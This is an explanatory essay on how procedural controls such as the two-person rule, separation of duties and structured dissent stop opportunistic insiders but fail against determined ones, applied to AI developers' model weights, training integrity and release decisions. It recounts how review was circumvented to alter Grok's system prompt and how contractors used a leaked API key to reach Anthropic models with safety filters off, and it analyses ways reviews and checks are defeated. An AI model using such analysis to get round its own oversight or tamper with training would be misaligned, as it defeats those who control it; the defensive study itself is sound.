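# What organisational controls can and cannot do against a determined insider

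## What are organisational controls, and who is a determined insider?

An organisational control is a rule about who may do what, who must approve it and what record must be kept. Security staff also call these rules procedural or administrative controls. Banks, hospitals, nuclear sites and software companies depend on them. For example, a cashier needs a supervisor's signature for a large withdrawal, and a technician signs for the key to a store room. Such controls work only as far as people follow them and notice when a colleague does not. A technical control, by contrast, is a restriction that software, hardware or a physical barrier enforces, whatever the person intends.

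Organisations that hold something dangerous or very valuable use organisational controls. These organisations now include companies that develop advanced AI. Some of the threat they face comes from insiders, who are people with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, including contractors. Nearly all insiders are honest. A determined insider is one who has decided to steal or cause harm, is willing to plan and wait, and accepts personal risk.

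### Kinds of control

In practice, organisational and technical controls mix. A bank may require clerks to get a colleague's approval before sending more than £10,000. If this rule exists only in the staff handbook, it is purely organisational. If the payment system refuses to transmit the money until a second person logs in, a technical control enforces part of it. The software can enforce only the second login, so the bank still relies on the colleague to read the invoice.

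The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes much the same distinction in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), its guide for states and nuclear operators. It classes procedures, confidentiality rules, inspections and the two-person rule as administrative measures, and surveillance equipment and hardened computer networks as technical ones. It recommends layers of both, so that an insider has to get past several.

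Controls also differ in when they act. The IAEA divides them into preventive and protective measures. Preventive measures reduce the number of people who might do harm before they receive access, and then reduce opportunities for harm. Protective measures detect, delay or respond to an act that has begun, or limit its consequences. A background check before hiring is preventive. A weekly inspection of the access log is protective because it can detect an act. An off-site copy of the company's records is also protective, since it limits what a saboteur can destroy.

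The value of detection depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider guide in September 2026, it cited research that put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). An auditor who uncovers a fraud after 81 days can stop the next payment and perhaps recover some of the earlier ones, but nobody can take back a file that a thief copied on the first day. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells federal managers to prioritise preventive controls.

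### Structured dissent, the two-person rule and separation of duties

Structured dissent is a procedure in which someone must argue against a decision on the record and the decision-maker must respond. Suppose a software company plans to release a new version of its product. One engineer is assigned to write the case for delay, and the manager cannot approve the release without replying in writing. The manager can still overrule the engineer, but colleagues can read the objection and the reply afterwards.

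The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive act, each able to recognise a wrong one. In a bank, one officer enters a large transfer, and another compares the account number with the invoice before releasing the money. Recognising a wrong act is the demanding part. An officer who doesn't know what a genuine invoice from that supplier looks like adds little more than a signature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the rule in its catalogue of security controls as "dual authorization". According to the text reproduced on G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53* page, NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty among staff, and to consider the harm that waiting for a second approval could do in an emergency that needs an immediate response.

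Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can start, approve, carry out and record it. For a change to a bank's software, one engineer writes the code, a colleague approves it, a release team installs it, and someone outside all three groups keeps the log. Each person may see only one stage, whereas under the two-person rule both people look at the same act. The protection is that a fraud would have to pass through several people. NIST's entry on separation of duties, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, includes a rule that security staff who grant access should not also run the audit.

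The same entry limits its claim to wrongdoing "without collusion". Collusion means that two or more people secretly cooperate to defeat a control that depends on them acting independently. *Separation of Duties*, the Missouri Office of Administration's guideline for state agencies, states the underlying assumption that two authorised people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. That is plausible, but conspiracy is not necessarily rare. The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* reports that several insiders regularly conspire in thefts outside the nuclear industry.

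### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA describes insiders by three advantages they may have over an outsider. Access covers the places, equipment, computer systems and information that a job requires, including remote logins. Authority is the power to carry out operations and direct other employees. Knowledge ranges from slight to expert, and may include how to get past protective measures.

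One of these can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a manager at headquarters who can hardly enter the plant but has the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order that sends material to an outside location. Authority also makes management override possible, in which a senior person uses legitimate authority to set aside a control. This can be done without breaking in, and the subordinates who comply may believe they are doing their jobs.

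Insiders can hold any rank, and many are not employees. The IAEA counts vendors, contractors, emergency crews and visiting inspectors as potential insider threats if they have occasional authorised access. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* goes further and includes anyone who *had* access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Past access matters because former employees still know what they learned about an organisation after it cancels their badges and passwords.

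### Degrees of intent

Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies lessons from personnel security to AI systems, calls a person an insider only if they break an organisation's trust and could do harm by doing so. The wider definition, which covers everyone with access, is more useful for judging procedures, because a procedure applies to the whole staff and affects people differently.

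Careless insiders intend no harm. CISA separates negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from those who have accidents. Holding a secure door open for a stranger is negligence, while accidentally emailing a confidential document to a competitor by mistyping the address is an accident. The overview *Malicious Insider Threats* recommends better training or procedures for honest mistakes, and better worker engagement for negligence.

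An opportunistic insider acts without a plan, breaking a rule when it is easy and seems unlikely to be noticed, and stopping when it becomes hard or risky. A typical example is an employee who pads travel expenses because nobody asks for receipts, and stops when the finance office starts asking.

Others do harm on behalf of an outsider. Social engineering means deceiving or pressing people into granting access or approval they should refuse, and its victims may never learn what they took part in. The IAEA calls a person exploited in this way an unwitting insider. A blackmailed employee, by contrast, knows what is going on. The difference matters for any control that relies on colleagues. A puzzled colleague's question may be enough to make a deceived employee, who never wanted to do harm, see the deception, but a blackmailed employee has a reason to lie in reply.

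A determined insider may have any of the motives the IAEA lists: money, ideology, revenge, ego or coercion. Determined insiders differ from others in their willingness to prepare and to take risks. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider adversary to stop once identification becomes likely. Such a person might risk the theft being noticed, but probably not being identified as the thief. A determined insider may carry on anyway, or may have planned the act so that identification never becomes likely. Martin and Mercer treat intent and outside influence as separate scales, and judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, have the greatest potential for harm.

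These grades describe a person at a given time. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after they joined, rather than joining with hostile plans. A careless employee can fall into debt, and an opportunist who has got away with small thefts can start planning a large one.

### System knowledge

System knowledge means knowing how the controls work in practice, including what is checked, who checks it, and what is ignored. It is narrower than the general knowledge in the IAEA's scheme, and an insider can have rank or access without it.

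Suppose a clerk has worked in a company's accounts department for eleven years. She cannot approve payments, and her login opens fewer systems than her manager's. Each month she compiles a report of payments just under the amount that requires a second signature. The manager who asked for the report retired four years ago, and his successor files it unopened. The finance director, who could approve almost any payment, has read the control manual and believes the report guards against fraud as the manual describes, but the clerk knows that it doesn't.

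An honest clerk's knowledge makes her the person to ask about repairing the control, but if she turns against the organisation, that knowledge will help her more than a promotion would. The organisation cannot easily measure it, because no database lists who knows which reports go unread. Her knowledge also grows with time in the job, and in many organisations her access does too. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees who change roles keep their old access rights.

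Intent and knowledge of the system vary independently. A new recruit may be ready to go to prison but not know where the cameras point, while a veteran who knows every gap may never think of using one. An insider with both resolve and knowledge is the difficult case for any procedure. A determined recruit who is patient can acquire that knowledge, since insiders can take months or years to plan, as the Nautilus Institute observes.

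### What an AI developer has to protect

For a company that trains advanced AI models, the most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND, an American policy research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker a developer could withstand. It calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, and Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre there, explained why in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Estimates put the cost of training GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, at $78 million, while running a finished model costs a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A thief pays only the running cost. The developer's other safeguards also stop working, because nobody monitors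 a private copy and its new owner can train it not to refuse requests.

Nevo also calculated the risk of a leak when many people have access. If fifty employees can read the weights, the company is 98% confident in each of them, and they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one does is nearly two in three. The 98% is an illustration, not a measured rate, but the calculation shows why the number of people with access matters as much as their trustworthiness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

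Research methods are harder to protect than model weights, which are files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), studies the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance. A stolen method can improve every model a thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation at a party. Technical controls can do little to contain them, so protection depends more on rules about who learns what. The public record does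 include a conviction for this kind of theft. A former Google engineer stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recounts.

A developer must also protect the integrity of training and safety tests, which in information security means keeping data and systems authentic and free of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity has received far less attention than secrecy. They worry that someone could secretly change what a model learns so that it performs badly or serves the attacker's interests. They consider hostile states the most likely attackers. An outsider can plant harmful text in the public data that developers collect, but tampering with the private data used in later stages of training generally requires inside access. Stealing a copy of a model's weights doesn't change how the model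 works, whereas secret tampering leaves the company trusting an altered model. If the same person can also falsify the safety tests, the problem may go undetected until customers encounter it.

Seniority is a poor guide to who could do this. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives often have the authority to override security controls, while junior engineers handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered models, cites a press report about an intern who allegedly sabotaged a company's model training, though few details are public.

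Finally, there are decisions about whether a model is safe enough to offer to customers or to use widely inside the company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires a safety framework that covers the assessment of risks and safeguards as part of these decisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An insider could corrupt such a decision without stealing or altering anything. Leaving a worrying result out of a summary, or overruling the colleague who raised it, may be enough. Encryption offers no protection against this, and structured dissent is one of the few controls designed for it.

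Other fields have had to state the limits of their protection. Auditors offer "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that controls work, and nuclear authorities define a "design basis threat", the attacker against whom a site must be protected. An AI developer that relies on procedures likewise has to work out which of these insiders a procedure stops and what it can truthfully promise about the rest.

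## Why do structured dissent and second-person review stop opportunists and simple deception?

Many people who get round a procedure want something modest, such as meeting a deadline or trying out a system they aren't supposed to use. A shortcut suits them if it is quick, private and easy to explain away if anyone asks. Structured dissent and second-person review make those conditions harder to meet. They also make deception harder for an outsider, who has to fool a second employee after fooling the first.

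### A release decision, step by step

A hypothetical AI company plans to release a new version of its coding assistant. In one safety test, the model wrote working malware in 4 of 200 attempts, and the company's limit is one. Fixing the problem and repeating the test would take nine days. The product manager doesn't want to hurt anyone, but his bonus depends on the launch date. He thinks the four cases are flukes and would rather nobody discussed them.

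The process starts with a written proposal, on a form that lists every required test with a space for the result. Without the form, the insider could present the good results at a meeting and leave out the bad one, and nobody could later prove that the omission was deliberate. The form means he must enter the bad result, leave a visible gap or write a false number above his own signature. Some people who would stay silent about a bad result will balk at writing down a lie.

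The head of safety then assigns an objector, an engineer from another team who can open the raw test results and has two working days to read them. The manager cannot choose a friend as the objector, and he cannot rush the request through. Without that review time, a request that arrives at five o'clock on Wednesday, with a customer waiting, is often approved because nobody has time to look at it.

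On the second day the engineer files her objection that the malware test went over the limit and nobody has repeated it. If she had only mentioned this over lunch, the manager could have ignored it. Now the result is in a document that other staff can read and he cannot edit, so he can no longer keep it secret.

He has to answer in writing before the release can go ahead. He may write that the four cases were flukes, but he has to give a reason, which anyone can check against the test logs. If the model helps someone break into a hospital's computers in March, he cannot claim that he never heard of the problem or thought a colleague had dealt with it.

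If the engineer finds the answer weak, she takes it to a director who has no stake in the launch bonus. The manager might still win, and he might deserve to, since the test could be faulty. But he would have to make his case to someone senior who knows about the objection. By now he probably prefers the nine-day delay, and he orders the fix.

None of these steps physically stopped him. If he had altered the raw results before the engineer opened them, he would have passed every stage with complete paperwork. But that would have taken access to the test system, some preparation and a willingness to commit fraud, and someone who only wanted to launch on Thursday was unlikely to go that far.

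### The deterrence sum

Suppose the bypass is worth 10 units to the manager, and the penalty is 100 units if someone discovers it. If the chance of discovery is *p* and he keeps the benefit either way, his expected result is 10 − 100*p*. At a 5% chance of discovery he gains 5 units on average, and at 40% he loses 30. He breaks even at 10%.

A procedure can raise the chance of discovery that far without a brilliant reviewer. Suppose the shortcut has a 5% chance of coming to light by accident. The company adds an objector who would notice it 30% of the time and a monthly log check that would catch it 10% of the time. If these chances are independent, the probability that the shortcut stays hidden is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60%, so the chance of discovery rises from 5% to about 40%.

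The effort needed to deceive the objector can also make the bypass not worthwhile. If the manager had to spend 6 units of work on a false account good enough to satisfy the objector, the bypass would leave him worse off even at the old 5% risk, since 10 − 6 − 5 = −1.

The result reverses again when the gain is large. With the same penalty of 100 and a 40% chance of discovery, someone who stands to gain 1,000 from a bypass can expect to end up 960 ahead (1,000 − 40). Even if discovery were certain, that person would be 900 ahead. Better detection deters only if discovery also takes the gain away, which is the assumption in the last column of the table.

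| Value of the bypass | Chance of discovery | Result if the person keeps the gain | Result if discovery cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | +5 | +4.5 |
| 10 | 40% | −30 | −34 |
| 1,000 | 40% | +960 | +560 |
| 1,000 | 100% | +900 | −100 |

Whether discovery cancels the insider's gain hardly matters for the small bypass but matters a great deal for the large one. Even if discovery does cancel the gain, the large bypass remains worthwhile until the chance of discovery exceeds about 91%. A company can reclaim a bonus but not a stolen copy of its model weights, so discovery doesn't always cancel the gain.

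The units are invented, and few people do such arithmetic before breaking a rule, but the calculation shows which quantities a procedure can change. It uses the risk and the penalty as the person perceives them. An employee who believes that reviewers sign everything will act as if the chance of discovery were 5%, whatever the official policy is. An insider who expects to be living abroad before anyone looks, or who is willing to go to prison for a cause, puts the penalty well below 100.

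Situational crime prevention, a method that the criminologist Ronald Clarke and colleagues developed at the British Home Office from the 1970s, rests on similar reasoning. It tries to change the setting of an offence rather than the offender's character. Derek Cornish and Clarke later sorted its techniques into five groups: increase the effort, increase the risk, reduce the reward, reduce provocation and remove excuses. The invented company's release process increases effort and risk and removes excuses. The company could also reduce the reward by separating the manager's bonus from the launch date. Provocation is easy to overlook, but a slow review can lead people to bypass it, because an employee who waits three weeks for a routine signature will start looking for a way to do without it.

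A control that covers only some targets can push offenders towards the rest. Britain required steering locks from 1971, but only on new cars, and thieves took fewer new cars and more old ones. In West Germany, where the locks became compulsory on all cars in the early 1960s, thefts fell. An AI company that reviews every major release but lets "minor updates" through unread should expect people to label some large changes as minor.

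### Deception and the second channel

Review also helps when a victim of social engineering has no idea that anything is wrong and so cannot be deterred, because the deceiver has to convince more people, through a channel he may not control.

A fraudster might forge an email from a chief executive telling a clerk to pay £48,000 into a supplier's new bank account by four o'clock. If the clerk's firm requires a call-back, she must first telephone the executive on the number in the staff directory. Forging the email gives the fraudster no control over that call, so he would have to intercept it or recruit whoever answers. The check fails if the clerk instead rings a number given in the email, because she will reach the fraudster.

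The Association for Financial Professionals' *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) includes another real example, from Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the American bank Truist. An employee in a meeting received an urgent, well-written email that appeared to come from the boss and asked for an immediate payment, but the boss was sitting in the next seat. Even a forger who can imitate a manager's writing can't control what the real manager says when asked in person.

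Dual approval of payments is weaker than a call-back against this kind of fraud if both approvers look at the same forged message. Suppose such emails fool one employee in five. If two approvers judge independently, an email fools both one time in 25, but that rate rises back towards one in five if the second assumes that the first has checked. PNC, another American bank, advises customers to use dual approval for significant transactions and to call a known contact whenever a supplier's payment details change.

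That advice comes from a bank, and people recommend these checks more confidently than the evidence justifies. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *Payments Fraud* (2026), 76% of organisations reported attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. The association's *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) found that many organisations lost money and that the most common threat was business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates or takes over a business email account. The 76% combines failed and successful attempts, so it doesn't show how often a second person stopped a payment. Researchers would have to compare similar firms with and without the checks to find out.

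Checking a request through a second channel fails if the fraudsters supply that channel. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong grew suspicious of an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee was reassured by a video call in which fraudsters had faked the officer and several colleagues, and sent them about HK$200 million (US$25 million). PNC now warns customers that a phone call, voicemail or video message may only appear to come from someone they trust. Because a familiar face or voice is poor evidence of identity, it is safer for the employee to start the call, using contact details from the company's own records.

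### What experiments on dissent found

An objector can also improve the decision itself. Psychologists have studied this mostly through the devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a proposal regardless of their own view. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe past research in which both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, where the objector must also offer a counter-proposal, improved group performance compared with expert-based approaches that involved no conflict.

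Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has long studied dissent, doubts that role-play captures what makes it valuable. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an excerpt from her work published in Spirituality & Health, she observes that people want the stimulation of disagreement without the dislike it brings. To test whether this is possible, researchers compared a sincere dissenter with an assigned one who made identical arguments, and sorted the thoughts that participants listed afterwards. If only the arguments mattered, the two dissenters should have had the same effect.

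In a first comparison with sincere dissent, a devil's advocate seemed to prompt people mainly to think of further support for the view they already held. That study left open what the advocate really believed, so *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested three versions. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know what the advocate believed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates on the number and quality of solutions that participants produced.

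Most surprisingly, assigning the role seems to have weakened the effect even when the advocate really held the assigned view and made the same arguments as the sincere dissenter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because it is impossible to argue properly with someone who is pretending. She adds that a lone challenger frees other people to disagree even when the challenger is wrong. At the invented AI company, an engineer who was mistaken about the malware test might still make it easier for a colleague to raise a different fault.

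Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible. An assigned objector is better than none, and a sincere one is better still. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. A company that wants good release decisions should therefore look first for an engineer who actually opposes the release, and assign someone to object only if it can't find one.

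All of these experiments measured the quality of judgements, solutions or decisions, not resistance to sabotage. Nobody in them had a reason to falsify the material under discussion, so they are not evidence that a devil's advocate can expose a saboteur. The case for structured dissent as a barrier to opportunists rests on the delay and the written record. Even an assigned objector who inspires nobody can read a test log and write down that a result is missing.

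### Two bypasses at AI companies

Two incidents at AI developers show what happens when someone can bypass second-person review. The first involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI traced the answers to a change in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any conversation starts.

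xAI had a review process for such changes but admitted that someone had "circumvented" it, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The statement gave no motive, and xAI did not disclose what happened to the staff involved, so we cannot tell whether the person was an opportunist or something worse. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Two such episodes in about three months suggest that skipping the review was not especially hard.

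xAI made two main changes. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone can read and comment on them. It also promised further checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. Publication raises the chance of discovery, provided that the published text is the one Grok actually uses. The additional checks matter more if they include software that refuses an unapproved change, because the review would then no longer depend on an employee choosing to ask for it. In May the change gave itself away, since Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. A subtler instruction might have lasted much longer.

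The other incident involved workers at outside vendors that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, pays to label data and rate the models' answers. In spring 2026 a few of these contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They then used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time. They had access to it for about two weeks, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

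Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip in April, contained the incident within 90 minutes, and closed the access path the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data. According to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. The company deserves credit for responding quickly, but the path had been open for several weeks before anyone there knew about it.

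A press account from the same month may describe the same people, though nobody has confirmed the link. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group tracking unreleased models had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group knew how Anthropic usually formed the web addresses of its models. A source said that they wanted to play with new models and meant no harm. If so, they were close to textbook opportunists seeking a small gain, and a modest chance of discovery might have deterred them.

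That chance was low on Anthropic's feedback platforms. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological-weapons filters for roughly 50,000 vendor workers from May 2025 to April 2026. It also switched off the record of what those filters would have flagged, so reviewers had no alerts to follow up. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The same account lists two-party approval among the company's controls on access to model weights, but the vendor workers needed only a working key to use the models, so that control did not apply to them.

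## Why does the same procedure fail against someone who knows the system well?

A curious contractor may stumble on a gap in the approval rules like the one at Anthropic, but an insider who knows the system well can look for one and wait months for it to open.

Anyone who relies on a review, whether by an assigned objector or a second signatory, assumes four things:

- The reviewer is independent of the person making the request.
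- The reviewer sees true and complete information.
- Every act that matters goes to a reviewer.
- The records are accurate.

These four assumptions held well enough against the product manager who wanted to launch on Thursday, because he wasn't prepared to commit fraud to get round them. A determined insider is prepared to commit fraud and needs only one assumption to fail, and knowing the system well largely means knowing which one is weakest.

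Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, trace part of the problem to habits from engineering. Many people in nuclear security come from safety work, where the dangers are accidents and natural disasters. These hazards do not adapt to precautions, but an insider who learns what the guards have prepared for can plan something else. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which insiders overwhelmingly exploited their knowledge of the security systems, creating access routes unknown to their employers.

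### How each assumption fails

A reviewer can lose independence through friendship or threats as well as bribes. The IAEA warns that the two-person rule works only while neither person becomes complacent, for example through long friendship. Two engineers who have shared an office for six years may sign each other's requests without reading them, and a patient insider has time to build that kind of relationship. Threats can have the same effect, as when robbers in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers who were both needed to open a vault.

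Reviewers often get their information from the person they are checking. A specialist who has prepared safety reports for years knows which figures the reviewers recalculate and which they accept. A report can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence is accurate. The invented company's release form lists every required test, but it exposes a missing result only if somebody thought to include that test.

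Rules requiring approval may apply only above a minimum amount, or only to some rooms, systems or hours. The IAEA asks nuclear operators to consider "protracted theft", in which an insider repeatedly takes quantities too small for the accounting system to detect. Gaps can also recur on a schedule. In the mid-2000s Matthew Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving the vault had to pass two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so staff switched it off that day and relied on the less sensitive Russian one, as everyone who worked there knew.

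Finally, an auditor who trusts a false record will confirm false information. A tamper-evident seal is a simple kind of record, because an unbroken seal is supposed to show that nobody has opened the container. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which researchers could defeat all 120 commonly used types of seal they tested, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection revealing it.

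### One honest reviewer, ten attempts

Honest reviewers who can be fooled are often a bigger risk than collusion. Suppose 2 of a company's 200 employees are corrupt, and a computer picks each reviewer at random from the requester's colleagues. When one of the two makes a request, the chance that the other reviews it is 1 in 199, or about 0.5%. If honest reviewers pass a plausible false request 10% of the time, the insider is about twenty times as likely to get through by fooling an honest colleague as by drawing the accomplice.

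The 0.5% figure assumes that only chance brings the two together, but real conspirators choose each other. Conspiracies were a minority of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, but at about 10% they are too common to ignore.

The honest reviewer's 10% error rate matters more if the insider can keep trying. The chance that ten separate attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. This applies if a refusal has no consequences for the insider, for example because they can reword the request and send it to someone who has not heard about the first refusal. If the first refusal triggers an inquiry that stops the insider, the chance of success stays at 10%.

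Most organisations fall in between, since a refusal only sometimes leads to questions. Let *p* be the chance that a reviewer passes the false request and *q* the chance that a refusal leads to an inquiry. An insider who never gives up succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With *p* at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Refusals that lead to an inquiry | Chance that a persistent insider eventually succeeds |
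|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 69% |
| 1 in 5 | 36% |
| 1 in 2 | 18% |
| All | 10% |

Following up just one refusal in five therefore removes most of the advantage of persistence, even if the reviewers' judgement does not improve. The formula treats every attempt as independent of the others. In practice a reviewer may recognise a request from last month, which helps the company, but the insider may also learn from each refusal what to change.

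If honest staff make 1,000 requests a month and reviewers refuse 5% of them, a policy of investigating every refusal produces 50 inquiries a month, nearly all into innocent people. Reviewers who dislike causing trouble for colleagues may start approving doubtful requests, and investigators may stop looking closely. Something similar happened to the guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, where a new detection system gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one. When three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the site in 2012, they set off several alarms before anyone came to look.

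The IAEA wants operators to investigate small irregularities, because an insider may create one to test how the system responds. It adds that signals that seem insignificant separately may reveal a malicious act when examined together. For an AI company, this means keeping refused requests in one place where the next reviewer can see them.

Repetition can also work against the insider. If each of twenty small thefts independently has a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being discovered is 64%. But as the IAEA points out, an insider can commit a single act and then wait to see whether anyone noticed. If the first theft went unnoticed because nobody ever checks that shelf, the next nineteen benefit from the same gap, so their risks are not independent.

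A 10% chance of success matters more when one success can do more harm, and at AI developers that harm is growing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that the models a company uses internally could dramatically increase the damage a malicious insider can inflict.

### Two reviewers, one false document

A second reviewer cuts that 10% to 1% if the two reviewers' errors are independent. But if both rely on the same false document, such as a forged email, the figure stays close to 10%.

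Adding reviewers helps little when some of their errors have the same cause. Suppose 8% of false requests come with a document convincing enough to fool anyone who relies on it, and each reviewer independently approves about 2.2% of the rest. One reviewer then approves about 10% of all false requests, two reviewers both approve 8.04%, and three all approve 8.00%. The rate never falls below 8%, however many reviewers the company adds, if they all rely on the document. A reviewer who reruns the test instead of reading the report could lower it.

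Engineers call this common-cause failure, where a single event defeats several safeguards that were supposed to fail separately. The space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals so that the second would hold if the first leaked, but cold weather stiffened both. On the night before the launch in January 1986, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters had dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal.

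Multiplying small probabilities together therefore often underestimates the risk. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, write that programme managers commonly believe a redundant component halves the chance of failure. That is true only if the components fail independently, which they rarely do. A second component still generally reduces the risk.

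### Can an extra guard make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that this could increase the risk. He gives three reasons in passages quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

An additional component can fail in a way that destroys all the others. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures are violent enough to disable every other engine. Suppose also that each engine fails on one flight in ten, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic easy. The plane crashes if any engine fails violently or if all of them fail. The chance of a crash is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis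 when it chose two engines for its 777. Adding an approver to a review carries a similar risk, because the new approver may need access to what the company is protecting and could steal it.

Sagan's second reason is "social shirking". Unlike engines, people know about each other, and may put in less effort if they believe a colleague will catch whatever they miss. The third is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they trust the backup, as the Challenger managers did. An AI company might similarly give more people access to its model weights because every copy needs two signatures.

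Matthew Bunn, who later wrote the guide on insider threats with Sagan, replied to the article in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agrees that guards affect one another's performance, but shows how much the results depend on Sagan's assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

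| Guards | Sagan's subtraction | Bunn's multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The two models give nearly the same result for two guards and completely different results for six. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large forces and their managers evidently don't believe that the sixth guard makes the other five useless. He notes that nobody has published data on how strong these effects are. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But the simulation was built on Sagan's own assumptions, so it shows what follows from them and cannot show how real guards behave.

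Bunn also argues that extra staff can protect against insiders. A site with very few guards may not have enough people for a two-person rule. If three attackers strike, one traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among twenty should make little difference.

In review procedures, the first few added reviewers provide most of the benefit. A second reviewer is usually worth having, but a fifth is hard to justify unless that person checks something the other four don't.

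### What a threshold can guarantee

Suppose a company has ten approvers and requires any *k* of them to sign before anyone can copy the model weights. The rule ensures that an honest approver must sign only while fewer than *k* approvers are corrupt. With *k* = 3, two corrupt approvers still need an honest colleague's signature, but three can approve a copy by themselves.

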